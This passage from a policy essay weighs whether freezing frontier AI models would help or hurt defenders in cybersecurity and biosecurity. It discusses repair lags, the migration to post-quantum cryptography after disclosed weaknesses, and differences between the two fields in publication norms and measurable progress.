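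A security practitioner interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* draws a parallel with US export restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s, which in the practitioner's view mainly delayed defenders. Those restrictions were closer to access limits than to a freeze, because they kept an existing tool from some of the people who needed it, while a freeze would stop new tools for attackers and defenders alike.

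The main reply is that a head start helps only defenders who can finish before it runs out. If the lag is six months, a browser maker that needs three months for repairs will finish in time. A factory that needs 36 months will be 30 months late, even if its suppliers have the best model. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that limiting access to new models gives defenders valuable time, but slow repairs limit what they can do with it.

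For slow defenders, each new model mostly adds work. They would lose little if the lead disappeared, and they would gain a period with no new capability levels to deal with. Attackers would stay at the frozen level, but that matters less if defenders keep removing the flaws that the frozen model can find.

Some forecasts of a long-term advantage for defenders do not depend on better models. In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a panel of US experts expects AI to favour attackers in the near term, because tasks such as writing exploits are easy to compress into fewer, faster steps, while defenders have to monitor systems, check alerts and coordinate people across teams. The panel thinks the balance could later shift towards defenders if investment and coordination continue, and both could continue during a freeze.

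The reply is weakest where protection needs a tool that does not exist yet. If it takes a much stronger model to write fixes that companies would trust enough to install at once, a freeze would delay the one thing that might reduce A for everybody. No one knows how strong such a model would have to be. If biotechnology favours attackers even when defenders have better models, as *Increased Compute Efficiency* suggests it may, defenders there would lose less by giving up their lead.

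On balance, the objection is a good argument against a freeze for software companies that update their own products, but a poor one for hospitals, factories and schools, which can't use a six-month lead anyway. A government could try to serve both groups by letting progress continue and lengthening the lag before each new model is released to the public. But with A = 18, the lag would have to rise from 6 months to 18 to remove the dangerous period, and every developer near the frontier would have to wait that long.

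### Cryptography: an early warning and a slow replacement

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 show how much a head start can help defenders, and how slowly they may use it. Most secure communication on the internet relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each depends on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve both problems. *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) says experts have expected such a computer in five to ten years. Governments and companies had therefore already agreed on replacements, known as post-quantum standards.

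That preparation is now useful against a different threat, because the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect the new standards. Defenders had a remedy before they knew of the problem, which almost never happens with a software flaw. But Segal writes that many operators have put off the change because quantum computers seemed remote and the change will be expensive, disruptive and require new equipment. Customers of large cloud companies will get part of the protection automatically, while small firms that keep important data on their own networks will probably struggle.

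Target dates for moving to quantum-resistant encryption are years apart. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their critical systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google has aimed for 2029 and that an executive order brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. The National Security Agency (NSA) has told operators of sensitive government systems to decide what to do about equipment they cannot update.

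Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker rediscovers one of the weaknesses in December 2027 and can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished at least five months earlier. Google would be exposed for one to two years if it kept to its target, and a federal agency that finished right at its deadline would be exposed for two to three. A freeze that kept attackers from rediscovering the weaknesses would have to last until about 2030 to protect the slowest agencies, and longer to protect private owners, who have no deadline.

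For some data, the deadline for switching to new encryption has already passed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If a spy agency recorded a diplomat's messages in 2025, adopting new encryption in 2027 will not protect them. They will be safe only if nobody finds a practical attack until they no longer matter.

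Outsiders cannot tell how urgent the problem is. ONCD, NSA, and CISA (the White House cyber office and two US security agencies) say there is no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and was briefed on the findings, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, has named no algorithms. This secrecy slows attackers, but it also leaves a hospital with no good way to decide which systems to replace first.

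A freeze could keep other developers from training a model able to repeat the discovery, but it could not stop human mathematicians, who now know that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is strong against a halt by American companies alone, but weaker against a worldwide freeze that adversaries also obeyed.

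A freeze would also interrupt testing of the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto reports that Anthropic found no practical way to break them but is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. If a stronger AI model could find a serious flaw in the new standards, it would be much better to learn this before the whole world has installed them. Attackers would also lack that stronger model during a freeze, but they could record messages now and decrypt them after the freeze ended.

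An attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, shows how little disruption a flaw can cause when it is found early. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's researchers and Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK substantially in 2026. No working system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything, and A was practically zero. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that, with so many systems about to change, this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". Green said this in July, and the December disclosures seem to strengthen his point. A freeze would do least harm to cryptography if it let a few trusted teams keep testing the new standards with the strongest models.

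### Why the habits of software security may not suit biology

Anthropic and OpenAI announced that a weakness existed but withheld the method. Computer security researchers usually go further and publish a flaw in full once the product's maker has had time to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that custom suits other fields. It was written after OpenAI had delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, when many of the arguments for and against the delay came from computer security.

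"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" lists factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

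Software does well by these standards. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. Dangerous viruses may be very different. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV, and knowing how to make a pathogen does little to help defenders if no good protection exists.

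Shevlane and Dafoe's example of door locks also applies to some software. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand, building by building. A factory controller that nobody can update remotely is much more like one of those locks than like a browser. Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable description of software therefore applies mainly to software that its maker updates.

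AI has changed some of these conditions since 2020. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publication matters most to people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. A model that explains technical papers, or turns a published fix into an exploit, brings less skilled people into this group. A model that finds flaws by itself takes the more skilled people out of it, because they no longer need the publication. In software, both changes make it more urgent to install fixes quickly. In biology, the first change is more worrying, because people who could not have followed a published method before may now be able to use it.

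A freeze would give defenders in both fields time, but biologists studying ways past DNA screening could not use it as efficiently as programmers who work in the open. Software companies can publish flaws, compare tools and let thousands of outsiders check their work. Biologists who find a way past screening have to be much more careful. Horvitz's team, for example, published its full study of redesigned toxins only after two years.

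### Comparing the two fields

| | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders remove the weakness? | Usually, by changing the code, though not in some old equipment | No, people remain open to infection, and vaccines cover only some pathogens |
| Who must act? | The software's maker, then every owner | About 200 makers of gene-length DNA and their governments, then almost everyone if an outbreak starts |
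| How many attackers are there? | Many, and they attack every day | Very few known attempts |
| How much harm can one success do? | Usually limited to one organisation, sometimes hundreds | Often none, but at worst a pandemic |
| Where can someone stop an attacker early? | In few places, since an attacker needs only a computer and a model | At DNA suppliers, and wherever people keep live pathogens |
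| Do defenders learn from failures? | Yes, within days | Rarely, and mostly from tests and natural outbreaks |

In cybersecurity, partial protection is worth having. If a freeze let 80% of schools bring their software up to date, attackers would still break into some of the others, but the total harm would be much lower. In biology, a single successful attack could do most of the harm, so defenders' progress should be measured by the chance that no attack succeeds.

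The spread of existing models could therefore outweigh better defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three groups can attempt a biological attack and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. If better screening halves each group's chance to 5%, the figure falls to 14%. But if the models keep spreading during the freeze and the number of capable groups grows to nine, it rises to 37%, even with better screening. To reduce the risk, a freeze in biology would have to be short, or defences would have to improve faster than the number of capable groups grew.

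The fields also differ in how anyone could tell when to end a freeze. In cybersecurity, governments could watch real attacks and run the frozen model on repaired systems. If the model found few serious flaws after a long search, and break-ins had fallen, defenders would be close to finished. The history of curl suggests that governments should search with several different tools before trusting such a result.

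Biology has no comparable signal. Suppose the chance of a serious deliberate outbreak is 1% a year and better defences cut it to 0.5%. A two-year freeze would pass without such an outbreak 98% of the time with the old defences and 99% of the time with the new ones, so two years without one would be almost no evidence that defences had improved. Governments would have to rely on tests instead, such as disguised orders placed with DNA suppliers or drills that measure how soon a health department acts on an alarm. If most suppliers still shipped dangerous sequences to fictitious customers at the end of the two years, the freeze would have given defenders little protection.
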